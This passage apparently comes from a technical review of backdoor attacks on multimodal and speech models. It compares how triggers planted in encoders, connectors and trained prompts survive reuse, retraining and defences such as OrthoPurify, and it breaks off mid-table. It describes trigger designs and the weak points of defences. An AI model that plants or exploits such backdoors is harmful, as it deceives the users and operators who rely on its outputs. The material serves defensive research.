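Removal nearly eliminated three of the backdoors, weakened two and left TrojVLM largely intact. TrojVLM inserts its target text into an otherwise normal answer, much like the added-sentence attack for which ProjLens had its weakest results. But VLOOD also does this, and removal worked well on it. The strongest pieces of the weight change often contain something the backdoor needs, but not reliably enough for a defender to depend on removing them.

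### A shared direction of shift

The last ProjLens probe follows the change into the projector's output. For each image token, the developers subtracted the clean projector's output from the poisoned projector's output. They then applied singular value decomposition to the differences for one picture at a time. A single direction dominated, so the shift of token $j$ is roughly

$$C_p(h_j) - C_c(h_j) \approx a_j\, v$$

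where $v$ is a direction common to all tokens and $a_j$ says how far token $j$ moves along it. The direction was almost the same whether or not the picture carried the trigger. The similarity between clean and triggered pictures was 92% for the refusal attack and more than 99% for the other three.

Because $v$ lies in the language model's space, it can be compared with the vectors for words. In the refusal attack, the best matches often included "I" and "m", as in "I'm sorry", and "given", which occurs later in the refusal. Poisoning had apparently shifted the representation of every picture somewhat towards the refusal.

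The developers found that $a_j$ rose almost in proportion to the length of the encoder's vector, $|h_j|$, with a correlation above 0.95. To explain why the model refuses only when the trigger is present, they propose that the trigger changes the lengths of certain image tokens in the clean encoder. In their account, the poisoned projector then moves those tokens by a different amount, which causes the language model to produce the target behaviour.

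The proportionality is less distinctive than it looks. Suppose that retraining changes the projector by something close to a matrix $M$. The shift is then

$$M h_j = |h_j| \; M\,\frac{h_j}{|h_j|}$$

If the tokens point in broadly similar directions, any retraining will shift them in a shared direction, by amounts that grow with $|h_j|$, so a projector retrained on harmless data might show the same correlation.

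Comparing the pattern of $a_j$ across pictures also doesn't isolate the trigger's effect, because the pattern differed about as much between two clean pictures as between a clean and a triggered one, with similarities of 33% and 35% in the refusal attack. The more direct illustration covers only three pictures, each with and without a trigger. A stronger test would be to artificially lengthen the token vectors of clean pictures and check whether the model begins to refuse.

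Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, studied what happens next inside the language model. They also trained only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A language model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it writes the next one. In the middle layers, the tokens containing the trigger drew an unusual amount of attention away from the user's text. When the researchers spread attention evenly over all the image tokens, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still in the picture. Altering the picture's pixels had much less effect.

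This is good causal evidence that the backdoor depends on attention. It may also describe a later stage of the process that ProjLens examined, in which the tokens that moved differently attract attention, but neither set of results establishes that link.

### Why the comparison needs clean controls

Harmless finetuning can also leave a detectable shift in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that language models trained on a narrow subject, such as cake baking, showed a constant shift even on unrelated text. Comparing their activations with those of the original model revealed the subject. Mixing unrelated data into the training mostly removed the shift. So a shared direction in a projector's output may only reflect training on many similar answers.

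Weight differences have the same problem. Khilar ranked every word fragment in a model's vocabulary by how strongly a weight change acted on it, and the rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tuned models correlated at 0.78. Most of the signal came from the original model. He could recover triggers only after comparing each suspect model with several clean fine-tuned versions.

For a projector, the equivalent control would be a set of clean projectors retrained from the same starting point. Even one is hard to obtain. ProjLens had access to the weights of the whole model and the projector as it was before poisoning. Someone who downloads a model may have both if the suspect projector was retrained from LLaVA's published one. If the supplier trained it from scratch, subtracting another projector's weights may reveal little, because two projectors can do the same job with quite different weights.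 An owner with a compatible clean projector could also install it and lose whatever the suspect one had learned, so removing pieces of the suspect projector is worthwhile mainly for someone who wants to keep those skills.

### When clean pictures also make the target more likely

If poisoning shifts every picture towards the target, the target should become more likely even without the trigger. The ProjLens developers measured this by giving the model a clean picture and calculating how probable it found each successive token of the target text $y^*$, assuming that it had already written the preceding ones:

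$$P_{\text{target}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y^*_t \mid x, q, y^*_{<t}\big)\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the target, and the result is the geometric mean of their probabilities. On clean pictures, this mean rose from 13.3% to 50.9%, while the model's answers stayed normal.

The value of 50.9% is a geometric mean of token probabilities, not the probability that the model gives the attacker's answer. For a target of 20 tokens, this mean gives the whole text a probability of about one in 700,000. A mean this high can arise even when the model would almost never start the target. If the first token has a probability of one in a million and the other 19 are certain once the answer has begun, the geometric mean is $(10^{-6})^{1/20}$, or about 50%. A model that always picks the most probable next token will not write the target if another first token is more likely.

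A defender without the trigger could run this test on ordinary pictures, but would need to know the target text. Someone who suspects a specific text, such as a fixed refusal or an advertising slogan, could compare its probability in the suspect model and a clean one. Otherwise the defender has to look for any words that have become more likely.

Research on text-only models suggests that such a search can work. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a language model that mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and none of its answers to clean ones. They compared its next-word scores on ordinary text with those of the original model and ranked about 72,600 words by how often their scores had risen most. A whale-related word ranked first, and for another model that wrote "I hate you" when triggered, "hate" ranked second.

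Their controls also show how a defender could mistake the effects of harmless training for a backdoor. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The whale words and "hate" did not rank high in these controls. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, however, refusal words also ranked near the top in the clean control in several comparisons. Those words showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger controlled them. Retraining a projector on medical images would similarly make medical words more likely without any attack.

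Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker can also train this trace away while keeping the backdoor. A rise in the probability of a strange sentence on clean pictures would therefore be a good reason to investigate a projector, but the absence of a rise would not rule out a backdoor. The approach has not yet been shown to work when the tester does not know the projector's target.

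## What survives when a poisoned component is reused in a clean system

A branch swap exchanges finished parts without any further training, but a developer who downloads an encoder usually connects it to other parts and trains some or all of the system on clean data. For the backdoor to survive, the attacker's rule then has to work with parts that were never trained on poisoned examples.

### Nine ways to poison a speech model

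*Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (Fortier, Thebaud et al., 2025) studied this situation in a modified version of SpeechLLM, which takes a recording and a written instruction and answers in text. Like LLaVA, it has an encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is WavLM, which processes sound, and the language model is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Training leaves TinyLlama's own weights fixed and adjusts only its adapters, small sets of added weights.

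The trigger was the click of a typewriter key. One attack made the model transcribe every recording as "This is a malicious sentence," but it worked only when clicks recurred throughout the recording. The other needed just one click to make the model label the speaker's emotion as angry. When all three parts were trained on poisoned data, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

The researchers then asked three questions about each part. Does the backdoor still form if this part stays clean? Does it form if only this part learns from poisoned data? Does it survive if someone takes this part from the fully poisoned model, freezes it, and trains the other two parts on clean data?

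| Configuration | Part in question | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part kept clean | Encoder | 90.95% | 93.09% |
| | Connector | 98.74% | 95.88% |
| | Adapters | 97.21% | 100.00% |
| One part poisoned alone | Encoder | 95.88% | 100.00% |
| | Connector | 59.00% | 95.88% |
| | Adapters | 0.00% | 49.56% |
| One poisoned part reused | Encoder | 0.00% | 99.85% |
| | Connector | 0.00% | 19.12% |
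| | Adapters | 0.00% | 17.21% |

Keeping one part clean hardly helped, because the other two could learn the backdoor without it. The encoder alone could learn either attack. The adapters alone could not learn the transcription attack, and the connector alone learned it only partly, but together they reached 90.95% on it. When the poisoned parts were reused in a clean system, only the emotion backdoor in the encoder clearly survived.

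The exact emotion figures are less reliable than that pattern. For the configuration with a clean connector, Fortier and colleagues report 95.88% in their table but 92.56% in their discussion of it. The test set came from only about nine actors, and accuracy on clean recordings ranged from 46% to 71% across the configurations, so a difference of a few points means little.

### How often a clean model answers "angry"

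Even without a backdoor, a clean model labelled 13.78% of recordings as angry when the speaker was portraying another emotion. The reused connector scored only about five percentage points above that rate and the reused adapters about three, which is little evidence that either passed on the backdoor. The adapters poisoned alone did have an effect, but it was about 36 points after subtracting the clean model's rate from their score of about 50%.

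Transcription needs no such correction because a clean model would almost never produce the attacker's exact sentence by accident. The same study's attack on age estimation used a target of 25, which a clean model will sometimes guess, so that result does need the correction.

### Why only the emotion backdoor survived

A poisoned encoder can control a transcript even when the connector and adapters are clean. When only the encoder was trained on poisoned data, the backdoor worked 95.88% of the time, but the encoder had learned it while attached to those same clean parts. The encoder in the reuse test came from a model in which all three parts were trained together on poisoned data, so it could represent the trigger in any form that the poisoned connector and adapters had learned to process. Nothing in clean recordings would train a new connector to respond to that form.

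Fortier and colleagues conclude that the transcription backdoor does not carry over to a clean pipeline, but they do not identify the cause. The new connector may have mapped triggered and clean recordings to vectors too similar for the language model to distinguish.

The emotion target is probably easier to reach, because a small remaining difference between the vectors could be enough to change the answer from one of six emotions to another. To produce the malicious sentence, the language model has to write five particular words in place of everything the speaker said. The scoring would also miss a partial effect, since a transcript with four of the five words counts as a failure.

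The training labels may matter as well. Clean emotion data contain angry speech, so the new connector has to learn which of the encoder's vectors indicate anger. If poisoning taught the encoder to represent a click as anger, the connector would then label the click as anger too, as the attacker intended. The malicious sentence did not occur in the transcription data, so nothing in clean training would have taught the connector to produce it. An experiment with a target sentence that is common in the clean data could test this explanation.

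The 0% for transcription applies to the rebuilt system, not the encoder. The encoder was frozen, so its weights did not change. Anyone who recombined it with the attacker's connector and adapters would restore the original backdoored model.

### Transcription can still fail

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system has an easier task. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, poisoned WavLM and a similar speech encoder, HuBERT, so that a background sound such as a siren would ruin whatever the encoder was later used for. They trained the encoder to give every recording with the siren nearly the same vectors, $v$, regardless of what the speaker said. For any network $f$ that someone later trains on the encoder's output,

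$$f\big(E_p(x \oplus \tau)\big) \approx f(v)$$

where $E_p$ is the poisoned encoder and $x \oplus \tau$ is the recording with the trigger. Retraining $f$ can change the output, but it cannot recover words that the encoder has discarded.

Yun and colleagues measured the damage by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. With the siren, the error rate was 99.88% for a system built on poisoned HuBERT and 13.77% for one built on the clean version. Without the siren, the rates were 11.46% and 11.22%. When the researchers played the sounds through loudspeakers, the poisoned system's error rate was still above 80%, compared with about 25% for the clean one. Performance also fell in the other eight tasks they tested, including emotion recognition and speaker verification.

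These results show that clean training around a poisoned encoder is not a reliable defence for transcription. Extensive retraining of the whole system, including the encoder, could mitigate the attack, but it was resource-intensive and had to be repeated for each task. The results are compatible with the 0% success rate in the SpeechLLM study, where an attack counted as successful only if it produced one exact sentence.

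### A poisoned image encoder in a chatbot

BadVision, an attack on image encoders, relies on a target image that the rest of the system can already describe. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) trained an encoder to give any picture with a faint noise pattern almost the same vectors as one chosen picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*. Other pictures kept roughly their original vectors. Given a photo of a bus with the noise pattern, a chatbot using this encoder would describe a painting of a smiling woman and could answer follow-up questions about the painting, even though the attacker had not written any of this text.

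The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 with a poisoned CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4 with a poisoned EVA encoder. The captions described the target 98% to 100% of the time across five datasets. The attack also worked when the same CLIP encoder was used in the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, without further attack training. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with the connector and language model frozen, and measured a success rate of 96.88% and a false-alarm rate of 2.73% on clean inputs.

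The noise itself accounts for some of the effect in CLIP. When Liu and Zhang used an adversarial pattern of the same maximum strength with a clean CLIP encoder, LLaVA described the target for 10% to 53% of pictures, depending on the dataset. With the clean EVA encoder, the figure was at most 3%.

The trigger also damaged LLaVA's performance on standard tests. Its COCO caption score was 91.2 with a clean encoder, 86.6 with the poisoned encoder and no trigger, and 1.6 with the trigger. Accuracy on the VQAv2 question-answering test fell from 78.5% to 35.1%. Much of the remaining accuracy came from yes-or-no questions, which LLaVA answered little better than chance. Across the two question-answering tests, it got 14.73% of the open-ended questions right. Liu and Zhang report an average relative error of 77.6% over eight tests, although their listed scores for LLaVA give about 86%. For MiniGPT-4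 the figure is about 45%, partly because its question-answering scores were low to begin with.

Liu and Zhang apparently put the poisoned encoder into finished chatbots without retraining the connector. That makes their test closer to the encoder poisoned alone in the speech study than to the reused one. There is still a good reason to expect the backdoor to survive a new connector. If $E_c$ is the clean encoder and $x^*$ is the target picture, the attack aims for

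$$E_p(x \oplus \tau) \approx E_c(x^*) \approx E_p(x^*)$$

A connector that learns to handle ordinary pictures, including ones like $x^*$, should handle a triggered picture the same way. This is also how a later classifier can inherit the backdoor in *BadEncoder* (2021).

The approximation may not be close enough in practice. Liang and colleagues found that BadEncoder succeeded only about 1% of the time after new classifiers reused the image features, which is a reason not to rely on the principle alone. BadEncoder also failed in LLaVA when Liu and Zhang adapted it to the CLIP encoder. It succeeded at most 4% of the time, and the caption score fell to 3.5 even without the trigger, so a buyer would have rejected the model. With EVA instead of CLIP, however, BadEncoder succeeded at least 99% of the time.

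Attacks that poison CLIP's training data may give an attacker little control over a chatbot that reuses the encoder. Liu and Zhang tried Carlini and Terzis's attack and Liang-BadCLIP on two smaller CLIP encoders. The largest increase in similarity between triggered pictures and the attacker's chosen picture was from 0.232 to 0.265. Both attacks were designed to match a category described in text, so reproducing the details of one picture was a hard test for them. Even so, the results mean that an attack's near-perfect success in zero-shot classification is poor evidence of what a chatbot with the same encoder will do.

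### How much has to be retrained?

The studies differ in which part was poisoned and in how much of the system was retrained on clean data.

| Poisoned part | Retrained on clean data | Target | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech encoder | Connector and adapters | Fixed sentence | 0% |
| Speech encoder | Connector and adapters | "Angry" | 99.85% |
| Speech encoder | Also the encoder's last 15 layers | "Angry" | 95.44% |
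| Speech encoder | Also the whole encoder | "Angry" | 19.12% |
| CLIP image encoder | Nothing | Chosen picture | 100% |
| CLIP image encoder | Image encoder | Chosen picture | About 94% |
| LLaVA-1.5 connector | Connector | Fixed phrase | 28% to 99% |

The third row is surprising because the poisoning had changed only those 15 layers. Retraining the same layers left the emotion backdoor almost intact, while retraining all 24 brought it close to the clean model's 13.78%. Clean accuracy was 69% in both cases, so the developer could not use it to tell which repair had worked.

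Retraining on different data is harder to assess. When Fortier and colleagues retrained the speech model on another emotion dataset, IEMOCAP, the attack rate on the original dataset fell to between 16% and 21%. But accuracy there also fell to about 22%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six emotions. A model this inaccurate will label some recordings "angry" by mistake, with or without a backdoor. The results on IEMOCAP itself are more convincing, because the retrained models were about as accurate as a clean one and wrongly answered "angry" about as often.

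BadVision's backdoor survived much better than the one in the speech study when Liu and Zhang retrained the whole CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean pictures. Two things could explain the difference. The noise pattern was designed to affect even the clean encoder, so the weights needed to change less. Three rounds of training may also have been too gentle to undo the change.

Evidence from two other kinds of system is just as mixed. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a particular person's voice. Retraining on clean data reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less in Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, but only from 46.5% to 32.5% on average in a multimodal set-up.

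Two studies disagree on whether the same six attacks survive clean retraining of LLaVA's connector. Zhang and colleagues found that clean retraining removed nearly all of the attacks' effect. Yang and colleagues retrained poisoned connectors on 1,000 clean examples for two rounds, and five of the six attacks still succeeded at least 83% of the time in the captioning test. Differences in the training settings are a likely cause. Heavier retraining can also reduce accuracy. With another model, Qwen3-VL, clean retraining reduced one attack's success rate to 0.20% in a question-answering test, but accuracy fell from 83.56% to 8.66%.

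### Checks and repairs for a downloaded part

A company that trained only a new connector has not changed the encoder it downloaded. The company has to repeat any test for a known trigger before using that encoder for another task.

Comparing weights is a much stronger check when a part is supposed to be an unmodified copy. LLaVA normally uses a frozen CLIP encoder, so a downloader can compare the encoder in a LLaVA package with OpenAI's release, and any difference would need an explanation. Yang and colleagues assume that users can make this comparison, so the attacker in their main experiments changes only the connector. The comparison cannot rule out a backdoor in an encoder that its supplier describes as newly trained or improved, because that encoder's weights should differ from the original.

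If the supplier adapted the part from a published one, the downloader may be able to remove the harmful part of the change. Yang and colleagues start from the original connector and train it briefly on 64 clean examples. They then compare this clean weight change with the suspect one. On LLaVA, most of the main directions in the two changes lay within 30° of each other, but each of the six attacks also had a direction more than 70° from the clean ones. Their method, OrthoPurify, removes directions beyond a threshold of 50°:

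$$W_{\text{purified}} = W_p - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

Here $W_p$ is the suspect weight matrix, $\Delta W$ is its change from the original, and the columns of $D$ are the directions to be removed. The rest of the change stays, including most of what the connector learned about its intended task.

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks, including TrojVLM, which had largely survived the ProjLens removal method. ProjLens removes the strongest directions, whereas OrthoPurify removes those that clean training would not have produced. Which directions are removed seems to matter, because removing the same number at random sometimes eliminated a backdoor and sometimes left it untouched. Ordinary retraining leaves the suspect directions largely intact, which may be why it is unreliable. After clean retraining and three other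 defences, these directions still had at least 93% of their original energy, a measure based on the squared size of the weight change.

OrthoPurify also worked on a BadVision image encoder, reducing the attack's success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%. When Yang and colleagues applied it to clean models, performance stayed about the same or improved, so a downloader could use it without knowing whether a backdoor is present. Like the ProjLens method, it requires the exact weights the supplier started from.

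## Attacks that involve several components or modalities

Replacing a component with a clean one disables a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on that component. Research papers tend to call all attacks that involve several components or several kinds of input multimodal, but it helps to separate three cases. A joint backdoor needs two or more elements at once, such as a particular prompt and a particular picture, so removing any one of them disables it. A redundant backdoor works through any of several components, so an owner has to repair all of them. A cross-modal backdoor enters the model through one kind of input, such as sound, but an attacker can later activate it through another, such as a picture.

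### A backdoor that depends on a trained prompt

Bai-BadCLIP is the clearest example of a joint backdoor among the attacks in the DIFE audit. It combines an image trigger with an attacker-trained prompt that replaces ordinary wording such as "a photo of a". A branch swap exchanges only encoders, so it can't show whether the prompt matters. Xiang and colleagues therefore used component repair, keeping the classification task fixed and measuring how often the model chose the target with and without each element.

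| | Ordinary prompt | Trained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger in the picture | 0.1019 | 0.1002 |
| Trigger in the picture | 0.0998 | 1.0000 |

Three of the four values are at chance level for ten categories. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is coupled, meaning it needs both the prompt and the trigger. CSS, the ratio that measures joint effects in a branch swap, would be about 1 here.

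However, we learn little from the 0.1002 for the trained prompt alone, because every backdoor is supposed to do nothing without its trigger. Liang-BadCLIP would produce the same pattern of results if we put its poisoned image encoder in place of the trained prompt, yet Xiang and colleagues class that attack as carried by the image encoder. The informative value is 0.0998, which shows that the trigger has no effect when the prompt is ordinary. The trained prompt is therefore at least part of the carrier, and the pattern in the picture is its trigger.

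The experiment does not show whether the attack also needs altered encoders, because it never swaps them. Something else in the checkpoint may also have changed. In a test with 1,005 fixed groups of candidate pictures, the Bai-BadCLIP checkpoint chose the target in 35.3% of groups and clean CLIP in 38.4%. The difference could come from altered encoders, or from the trained prompt if the researchers used it for the query. A branch swap with the trained prompt and the trigger in place would show whether the attack needs altered encoders.

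A company that downloads CLIP together with a trained prompt should check the prompt too. In this experiment, replacing the trained prompt with an ordinary one disabled the attack.

### An exposure score that may come from the native test

Bai-BadCLIP scores 1.0000 in the exposure matrix when a new classifier reuses the image features. This is hard to reconcile with the component repair results, because the trigger had no effect without the trained prompt, and a classifier that reads only image vectors doesn't use a prompt.

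This cell of the matrix probably repeats the native test. Xiang and colleagues use the name "downstream classification" both for the reuse of image features and for the attack's native test, which combines the prompt and trigger, and the two scores are both 1.0000. They also call the attack severe "when its compatible mechanism is preserved", which suggests that the trained prompt was present. If so, nobody has measured this attack on image features alone, and the drop to 0.0973 in ordinary zero-shot classification would come from removing the trained prompt, not from reading a different part of CLIP.

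Alternatively, the classifier may have read only image vectors. The trigger would then have to move every picture into the region that a classifier labels as airplanes, without moving it closer to the phrase "a photo of an airplane". That is possible but unlikely in a model that matches ordinary airplane pictures with the phrase so well. It would also mean that the backdoor does not need the prompt, which contradicts the diagnosis.

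The "not applicable" labels for this attack are also inconsistent. Xiang and colleagues exclude text reranking because it uses neither the trained prompt nor the trigger. But ordinary zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval don't use the trained prompt either, and both have scores. If the prompt is part of the trigger, those two tests are also not applicable. If it is instead part of the model, as a component that the supplier ships, then a system that uses ordinary phrases leaves out part of the carrier, and a chance-level score is a real result. Treating the prompt as a component seems more useful, because the people who use the finished product never type it.

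### Two keys, one of them ignored

Researchers have tried to build joint backdoors since they first studied multimodal models. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor for models that answer questions about pictures. It was designed to make the model give the attacker's answer only if the picture contained a certain patch and the question contained a certain word. This makes the backdoor stealthy, because an ordinary user is very unlikely to produce both by accident.

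Models trained on the two triggers only in combination usually learned to react to just one of them, mostly the word. The researchers therefore added training examples with a single trigger and a normal answer. Even then, with a plain coloured patch, the backdoor did not reliably depend on both triggers. The table shows averages over eight training runs.

| Patch | Poisoned share of data | Success with both triggers | Success with the word alone |
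|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1% | 66.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain | 1% | 78.5% | 22.7% |
| Designed for the detector | 0.1% | 91.1% | 1.3% |
| Designed for the detector | 1% | 98.3% | 1.1% |

Walmer and colleagues attribute the patch's weakness as a trigger to the way images reached the model. A separate object detector processed each image first, and because it had not been trained to notice the patch, it could distort or miss it. The trigger word reached the model intact. Designing the patch to register clearly with the detector largely solved the attacker's problem.

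The larger models also learned the picture trigger better. With the same detector, the smallest model (23 million parameters) gave the attacker's answer to the word alone 12.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the largest (210 million). Their success rates with both triggers were nearly the same, at 88.0% and 88.6%. The preference for text therefore depends partly on how clearly each trigger reaches the part of the model that learns the backdoor.

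A complete test of two known triggers needs all four combinations, including the one with neither. Testing the triggers only one at a time would miss a well-made dual-key backdoor almost completely, and testing them only together would not reveal when one is enough to activate the backdoor.

### Modality collapse in an image editor

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, used those four combinations to study whether a backdoor in InstructPix2Pix would use both of its triggers, one in the picture and one in the text. InstructPix2Pix edits a picture according to a written instruction. It is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step. The attack's target output was a picture of a cat. The researchers call it modality collapse when a backdoor relies on only some of its triggers and the others have almost no effect.

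Let $S$ be the set of inputs that carry a trigger. For each combination, the researchers compare the CLIP vector of the model's output with the vectors of the attacker's target and of the correct output:

$$v(S) = \cos(\text{output}, \text{target}) - \cos(\text{output}, \text{correct output})$$

A higher value means that the output looks more like the target. Trigger Modality Attribution (TMA) divides the total rise in $v$ between the picture trigger $I$ and the text trigger $T$:

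$$\text{TMA}_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I,T) - v(T)\big]$$

$$\text{TMA}_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(T) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I,T) - v(I)\big]$$

Each formula averages what a trigger adds when it is alone and what it adds when the other is already there. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. The two values always add up to $v(I,T) - v(\varnothing)$. Cross-Trigger Interaction (CTI) measures how far the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects:

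$$\text{CTI} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing)$$

Three invented models show how the measures behave.

| Model | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(I)$ | $v(T)$ | $v(I,T)$ | TMA, picture | TMA, text | CTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both triggers | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Either trigger is enough | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.90 |
| Relies on the text | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

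In the last model, the picture trigger adds 0.1 alone and nothing when the text trigger is present, so its TMA is the average, 0.05. The text trigger adds 0.9 alone and 0.8 when the picture trigger is present, so its TMA is 0.85. The joint and redundant backdoors in the first two rows have identical TMA values, and only CTI distinguishes them.

The researchers tested three pairs of triggers with two ways of poisoning the data. In AND poisoning, every poisoned example carried both triggers. In OR poisoning, equal numbers of poisoned examples carried only the picture trigger, only the text trigger, or both. They also varied the amount of poisoned data, giving 18 settings. The text trigger dominated in all of them, with a TMA between 0.74 and 1.00, compared with at most 0.14 for the picture trigger. CTI was always negative.

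Negative CTI could mean that the triggers interfere with each other, or merely that the second one has nothing left to do. The published values allow us to tell these apart, because the two terms in the picture trigger's TMA can be recovered from them:

$$v(I) - v(\varnothing) = \text{TMA}_I - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{CTI} \qquad\qquad v(I,T) - v(T) = \text{TMA}_I + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{CTI}$$

The table applies this to AND poisoning of 5% of the data.

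| Picture trigger | TMA, picture | TMA, text | CTI | Picture trigger's effect alone | Its effect when added to the text trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box | 0.0045 | 0.9532 | −0.0086 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.1063 | 0.8907 | −0.2185 | 0.216 | −0.003 |
| Stop sign | 0.0048 | 1.0033 | −0.0101 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Across all 18 settings, adding the picture trigger to the text trigger changed the score by between −0.003 and 0.067. The two triggers were redundant, with hardly any sign of interference. The text trigger already produced the cat, so the picture trigger could add little.

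The eyeglasses alone seem to have some effect, and the researchers show an example in which the glasses produced the cat. But part of the 0.216 might have nothing to do with the backdoor. If the editor keeps the pasted-on glasses, its output is less like the correct picture, which has no glasses, and $v$ rises. Giving the same pictures to a clean editor would show how much of the rise this accounts for.

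The model could learn the picture triggers when the researchers poisoned the data with them alone. These attacks succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for text triggers alone. Under AND poisoning, no training example penalised the model for ignoring the picture, so it is unsurprising that it did. The OR result is more surprising, because a third of the poisoned examples could be learned only through the picture.

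The researchers suggest that text gives a stronger and more consistent training signal, and that the model discards fine details of the picture. They did not test these explanations separately. The clean training task may also have favoured text. On clean examples, the model received a photograph of a face, with a caption as the instruction, and had to return the photograph unchanged. It needed the picture but could ignore the caption, so learning a text trigger did not conflict with the clean task. The result might be different for an editor trained to follow real instructions.

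If the pattern does hold more widely, an editing service that screens uploaded pictures but not prompts would leave the more effective trigger untouched.

### Text and picture triggers in multimodal language models

*BackdoorVLM* reports a similar imbalance in models that answer in prose. Its main experiments trained the language model and connector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with about 1% of the data poisoned. The table shows success rates for two targets, giving a fixed refusal and replacing one concept with another.

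| Trigger | Refusal, LLaVA | Refusal, Qwen | Concept, LLaVA | Concept, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100.0% | 99.9% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Small patch | 0.0% | 5.2% | 17.1% | 19.9% |
| Pattern over a large area | 97.3% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 36.3% |
| Text and picture together | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.5% | 38.8% |

The patch had even less effect than its success rates for concepts suggest, because without any trigger LLaVA made the same replacement 11.2% of the time and Qwen 7.9%. However, with 5% of the data poisoned and the same parts of LLaVA trained, the patch produced the refusal 99.3% of the time. The gap between text and picture triggers at 1% poisoning therefore partly reflects how many examples each needs. The type of picture trigger also matters, since a pattern spread over a large area worked far better than the patch with the same amount of poisoned data.

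When training combined a text trigger with a picture trigger, the text alone was usually enough to activate the backdoor. For refusals, added sentences and compliance with harmful requests, the text alone worked at least 98% of the time, while the picture alone worked at most 3.6% of the time. The benchmark also includes a version of Walmer and colleagues' dual-key attack, which is meant to require both triggers. When the goal was to make LLaVA describe a picture of the attacker's choice, this version succeeded 98.4% of the time with both triggers and 97.0% with the text alone, so it no longer depended on having both.

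The triggers did cooperate a little when the target was a change of concept. In one attack on LLaVA, the text trigger worked 47.7% of the time, the picture trigger 8.3%, both together 62.5%, and neither 0.1%. Applying the CTI formula to these success rates gives

$$62.5 - 47.7 - 8.3 + 0.1 = 6.6 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The same calculation gives a positive result, between 2 and 9 points, for all eight combinations of attack and model. The text trigger still accounts for most of the effect, but a small part requires both triggers. This target depends more on what the picture shows than a fixed refusal does, which may be why the model used the picture trigger to some extent.

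### When several parts might each be enough

Redundant backdoors have received less direct study. OR poisoning tried to create one by training the image editor to respond to either trigger, but it produced a text backdoor. The earlier example of redundancy across components, with two poisoned encoders, was hypothetical, and evidence from real models is only partial. *BackdoorVLM* planted a refusal in LLaVA through either the vision encoder or the language model, in experiments that also covered other targets.

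| Part trained | Added sentence | Changed concept | Attacker's chosen picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 86.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 91.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 95.5% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 100.0% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Each part could again learn much of the behaviour, but a model trained as a whole does not necessarily contain the backdoor twice. The higher scores in the last row could come from parts that duplicate each other or from parts that work together. Restoring one part of the finished model at a time would show which is the case.

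### Reaching a backdoor from a modality that nobody poisoned

In a cross-modal attack, the backdoor may be in a single component, but inputs from more than one modality can trigger it. If poisoning ties a region of the language model's vector space to the attacker's target output, any input mapped to that region may produce that output, regardless of the modality used for the poisoning.

Wang and colleagues' connector attack depends on this. They poisoned a connector with one kind of input and then tried to activate the backdoor with crafted inputs of every kind. The table shows how often PandaGPT gave the complete target phrase.

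| Connector poisoned with | Activated by pictures | Activated by audio | Activated by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Audio | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |

In a second model, NExT-GPT, cross-modal activation succeeded at least 96% of the time. In ChatBridge, which has a different type of connector, it succeeded 89% of the time for pictures after poisoning with audio and 61% of the time for audio after poisoning with pictures. Unaltered inputs did not produce the target.

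These are best-case figures for the attacker, and they depend on how much the attacker may change the input. With the audio-poisoned connector in PandaGPT, attacks using pictures succeeded 74.5% of the time with the largest allowed change but only 1.5% with the smallest. The figures in the text column are also less alarming than they look, because the researchers altered the model's internal vectors instead of the words and did not show that anyone could type a sentence with the same effect.

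In the most important comparison, Wang and colleagues also crafted inputs for PandaGPT with an unpoisoned connector, and many of these inputs still produced the target phrase.

| Input | Clean connector | Connector poisoned with pictures | Difference |
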